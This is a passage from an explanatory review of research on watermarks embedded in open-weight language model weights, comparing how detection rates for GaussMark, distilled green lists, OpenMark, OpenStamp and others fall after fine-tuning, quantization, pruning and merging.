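| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 1.0% | 4.92 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 1.0% | 6.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | GaussMark | 71.2% | 6.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | MarkTune | 98.2% | 6.75 |

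Length still matters a great deal. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the detection rate is 73.6% with 100 tokens and 41.4% with 50.

If MarkTune's changes to the weights reduce quality only slightly, ordinary training should be less likely to reverse them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the watermarked Qwen model with LoRA on about 49 million tokens of web text. The detection rate fell from 96.4% to 89.2% after 300 steps, 78.4% after 900 and 73.0% after 1,500. They report that it declined no faster than for GaussMark or a distilled green list, so MarkTune's advantage after fine-tuning seems to come largely from its higher initial detection rate.

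The initial noise also mattered. When the researchers skipped it and trained the original model directly for a high score, detection fell from 95.2% to 49.6% after the same 1,500 steps. Other changes to the MarkTune model also weakened the watermark. The detection rate was 75.4% after 8-bit quantization, 83.8% after light pruning and 58.4% after an equal merge with another model.

Zhao and colleagues did not test MarkTune against fine-tuning of all the model's weights, which is a more severe test than LoRA. In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, full fine-tuning on web text weakened GaussMark far more than LoRA did over the same number of steps. Zhao and colleagues describe a watermark that fully resists further training as an open problem.

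## Do the marks survive fine-tuning when they are tested?

In early 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues put several weight-embedded watermarks into the same model and tested them against the same changes. Full fine-tuning on general web text left them all too weak to be useful. Researchers have since designed watermarks that fade more slowly, but these still fade.

### One test for several watermarks

Gloaguen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B. After each change to the model, they had it continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens each and counted how many continuations the detector flagged at a 5% false positive rate. They fully fine-tuned the model on web text for up to 2,500 steps, or 41 million tokens, as in Gu and colleagues' earlier test.

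| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Christ and colleagues' noise | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4 method) | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | not tested | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the original model | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| LoRA on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |
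| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so the differences between 22%, 23% and 29% could easily be chance, but the fall from nearly 100% is too large to be chance. Most of that fall happened in the first 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens. A trace remains. For the green list, a detection rate of 22% corresponds to roughly 55 green tokens in 200, compared with the 50 expected by chance. But the detector misses almost four texts in five, even at a false positive rate too high for most uses.

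A distilled version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme did worse, falling from 81% to 9% after 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, close to the 5% expected by chance. Quantization and pruning hardly affected the watermark.

LoRA weakened the watermarks less than full fine-tuning did, but after 2,500 LoRA steps on web text, the detection rate was only 52% for the distilled green list and 62% for Christ and colleagues' noise. That noise is in the biases of the last layer, and LoRA changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. The noise was therefore still there, but the rest of the model had learned to compensate for it.

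Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to put the green list in weights that fine-tuning would not affect. They distilled it into the model, removed it by fine-tuning, and identified the weights the removal had relied on. They then distilled it again into only the other weights. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning, this version kept 69% on mathematics, compared with 55% for the ordinary version, but both fell to 22% on web text.

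The comparison leaves out Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning watermark because Gloaguen and colleagues could not train a model that carried it and still produced good enough text. *OpenStamp* reports similar trouble. With ordinary sampling, the detector found the watermark in only 25% of texts at a 1% false positive rate. Always picking the most likely token raised this to 99%, but more than half of the three-token sequences in a typical text were repeats.

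### The watermark fades fastest on the subject of the new training

Fine-tuning on mathematics seems to damage the watermarks much less than fine-tuning on web text, but the test prompts were news articles. Each training step adjusts the model's predictions in contexts that occur in the training text, and mathematics problems share few word sequences with news, so the model's news writing changes less. When Gloaguen and colleagues had the mathematics-trained models answer school mathematics problems, none of the watermarks survived.

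The same thing happens when a base model learns to follow instructions. *OpenStamp* trained watermarked copies of Llama 2 7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. After this training, at a 1% false positive rate, the distilled green list was detectable in 95% of news continuations but only 9% of answers to instructions. GaussMark was detectable in 78% of the news continuations and 30% of the answers, and Christ and colleagues' noise in 97% and 71%. Forgetting may not explain the whole gap. An answer to a direct question often leaves less choice of wording than a news story, and the study has no detection rates for answers from before the training.

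*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* reports a detection rate of around 98% before fine-tuning, at a 1% false positive rate. After fine-tuning on a particular subject or language, the rate fell to about 15–25% in that domain and 28–40% elsewhere. The researchers suspect that mathematical training also makes the model's mathematical writing more predictable, which would leave less room for a watermark.

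People who fine-tune a model on mathematics usually want to use it for mathematics, so a detection rate measured on news text overstates how much of the model's real output is still recognisable as watermarked.

### Longer distillation

If brief training can remove a watermark that was distilled briefly, a longer distillation might make the watermark more durable. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They distilled a green list into one pretrained copy using about 9 billion tokens, and trained another copy from scratch on the same watermarked probabilities. A third copy had a standard distillation with about 40 million tokens. All three started with detection rates of 100% at a 5% false positive rate. The table gives the rates after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, measured on 1,000 texts.

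| Distillation | After training on web text | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 66% |
| 9 billion tokens, pretrained model | 84% | 91% |
| 9 billion tokens, from scratch | 79% | 96% |

The extra distillation helped, especially against training on mathematics. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the model trained from scratch did best there because it had never learned from unmarked text. But after training on web text, the two longer distillations had detection rates of only 63% and 57% at a stricter 1% false positive rate.

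It is hard to say what this means for larger models, because GPT-2 was already a much easier case. After training on web text, the standard distillation kept 73% on GPT-2, while a similar watermark in Llama 2 7B kept 22%. The benefit of longer distillation also levelled off. In a further series of runs, distillation with about 1.4 billion tokens gave a more durable watermark than longer distillations did.

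Cost may be less of an obstacle than the researchers imply, at least for models that already exist. At the speed of Gu and colleagues' distillation, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 9 billion tokens would take about two weeks on four data-centre GPUs. Training from scratch would cost far more because the publisher would have to repeat all of pretraining.

### Training the model to resist removal

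An alternative to distilling a green list is to prepare the model for later changes while embedding the watermark. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark of this kind called OpenMark, first posted as PRO.

First, a small neural network replaces the hash function. It reads the previous ten words and gives every token in the vocabulary a bonus or penalty. Xue and colleagues train it together with the language model, so the pattern can adapt to what the model is able to learn. Without further constraints, this training would produce the easiest pattern to learn, which is no watermark. Extra terms in the loss prevent this by keeping the bonuses from shrinking to zero and from always favouring the same tokens. To test a text, the key holder runs the small network over it and averages the bonuses of its tokens.

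The second difference is a penalty for being easy to erase. Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text with the opposite watermark, full of the tokens that the original one discourages, destroyed the signal especially fast. They use such text during training to estimate which direction of change in the weights would do the most harm. The language model's loss is

L_mark(θ) + β [L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − αu)]

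Here θ stands for the weights, L_mark measures the distance from the watermarked teacher, and L_anti measures the distance from a teacher with the watermark reversed. The vector u is the direction in which L_anti rises fastest, so θ − αu is the model after a small step towards the reversed watermark. The bracketed term is how much that step would reduce L_anti. If it is small, later training in that direction should weaken the watermark less. The coefficient β sets how much this term counts.

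In Llama 3 8B, OpenMark's detection rate was 99% before fine-tuning, at a 5% false positive rate. It fell to 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics and to 37% after 1,500 steps. The best of three distilled watermarks, including the version that Gloaguen and colleagues had confined to selected weights, had detection rates of 48% and 23% at the same points. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on computer code, the rate was 39% for OpenMark and 30% for the best distilled watermark.

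OpenMark lasts longer, but it still misses nearly two-thirds of texts after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. At a 1% false positive rate, it misses 83%. These tests used prompts from general web pages, so detection rates on mathematical writing are probably even lower. The figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gloaguen and colleagues, whose distilled green list kept 55% after more steps on mathematics, in an older model.

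The merging study uses a similar idea to protect the watermark against merging. At each training step, the researchers temporarily average the model with the unmarked original in random proportions, and train it so that the average still produces watermarked text. This raised detection after merging by up to 51 percentage points. Merging two fine-tuned descendants of the watermarked model also recovered some of the signal that fine-tuning had weakened.

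### A watermark in the last layer

OpenStamp, from August 2026, needs no distillation. It changes only the unembedding layer, the matrix U that turns the model's last internal state h into logits. The publisher adds a second matrix, made of three parts:

logits = (U + GSP)h

P maps the internal state to a space where passages with similar meanings are close together. S turns the result into weights for 254 green lists. G adds each list's bonuses in proportion to its weight. The sum U + GSP is a single matrix the same size as U, so the published model has no extra component for a user to switch off.

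For each token in a text, the detector divides the token's probability under the watermarked model by its probability under the original model and takes the logarithm. It then averages these values over the text. As with GaussMark, the publisher has to keep the original weights private.

*OpenStamp* reports that its watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones. The researchers trained watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on web text with LoRA, for up to 2,500 steps or about 60 million tokens. All the watermarks weakened, but OpenStamp remained more detectable than a distilled green list, GaussMark or Christ and colleagues' noise. After instruction training, OpenStamp was detectable in 100% of Llama's news continuations and 70% of its answers to instructions, at a 1% false positive rate. For Mistral, the figures were 99.8% and 45%. In answers, Christ and colleagues'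 noise was about as detectable as OpenStamp for Llama and more detectable for Mistral, at 59%, but a user can delete that watermark.

Some of OpenStamp's lead may come from its detector. When the researchers used the same kind of detector on the other watermarks before any fine-tuning, all of them became easier to detect. In Llama, GaussMark's detection rate rose from 74% to 92% at a 0.1% false positive rate. A publisher could use this detector with those watermarks too, so the fairest test of durability would use it on all of them.

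The researchers also tried a crude way of deliberately removing the watermark, replacing the whole unembedding layer with random numbers and retraining it. After 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model, so discarding the layer is a bad attack. The test gives little evidence about attackers who keep the layer and adjust the model. The fine-tuning tests used only LoRA, which was the gentler method in Gloaguen and colleagues' comparison.

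### Why another test of OpenStamp gave much lower figures

In November 2026, a second group reported far lower detection rates for the same watermark. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027) fine-tuned the watermarked models on web text for 500 LoRA steps. Detection fell from 94.8% to 28.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 11.6% for Mistral 7B. Quantizing to 8 bits and pruning 30% of the weights had little effect.

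The training does not explain the difference between the two studies:

| Setting | *OpenStamp* | Shekhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| LoRA rank (size of the additions) | 16 | 16 |
| Training tokens per step | about 24,600 | about 4,100 |
| Unembedding layer | trained | left unchanged |
| Length of test texts | 200 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Detection threshold | set to flag 1% of unmarked texts | fixed; flagged none of 500 unmarked texts |

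If anything, Shekhar and colleagues trained more gently, using a sixth as much text per step and leaving the layer that holds the watermark unchanged. But their test was harder to pass, since the texts were less than a third as long and the threshold was stricter. A text counted as watermarked only if it was at least 100 times as likely under the watermarked model as under the original. This threshold guarantees a false positive rate of at most 1% for text from the original model, and the actual rate was probably well below that.

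Another of their results measures how much signal was left. If one text comes from the fine-tuned model and one from the unmarked original, the fine-tuned model's text scores higher 97.5% of the time for Llama and 93% for Mistral. If the scores of both kinds of text followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of unmarked texts would catch about 67% of Llama's 64-token texts and 41% of Mistral's. With 200 tokens, the figures would be about 99% and 91%. These are rough estimates, and real texts vary more than the calculation assumes, but they suggest that the two studies mostly agree about the watermark after 500 steps and differ in how much text they gave the detector. The lower figures are more relevant to a single paragraph.

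Shekhar and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the evidence that remains after a change to the model. For a given next token, the bound is the lowest average score that any change of a given size could leave. They measure size by span, the difference between the largest and smallest changes to any token's logit. In the worst case, the change raises the logits of all the tokens that count against the watermark and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the original model gives two groups of tokens a probability of 50% each, and the watermark changes this to 60% and 40%. Raising every logit in the second group by about 0.4 restores the even split and removes the evidence.

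A very small change to the logits can greatly weaken the evidence for a watermark if it goes in exactly the wrong direction. In the tests, a worst-case change with a span of about 0.4 would have halved the evidence at a typical position. LoRA changed the logits by an average span of 10.4 in Llama and 9.0 in Mistral, so the bound gives no useful guarantee that the mark will survive it. But most real changes are far from the worst case. Pruning changed Llama's logits by an average span of 7.9 but lowered detection by only four percentage points.

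A change to the model weakens the watermark if it lowers the logits of the tokens that the watermark raises. Shekhar and colleagues estimate the loss of evidence from the covariance between the watermark's bonuses and the later changes to the logits. For Llama after LoRA, the estimate was 0.216 per token and the measured loss was 0.211. Over 64 tokens, that loss adds up to about 13.5, nearly three times the detection threshold. Pruning and quantization reduced the evidence by at most about 0.01 per token. The researchers also derived an upper limit on the share of watermarked texts that the detector would miss, but it was 100% in every case, even for unmodified models.
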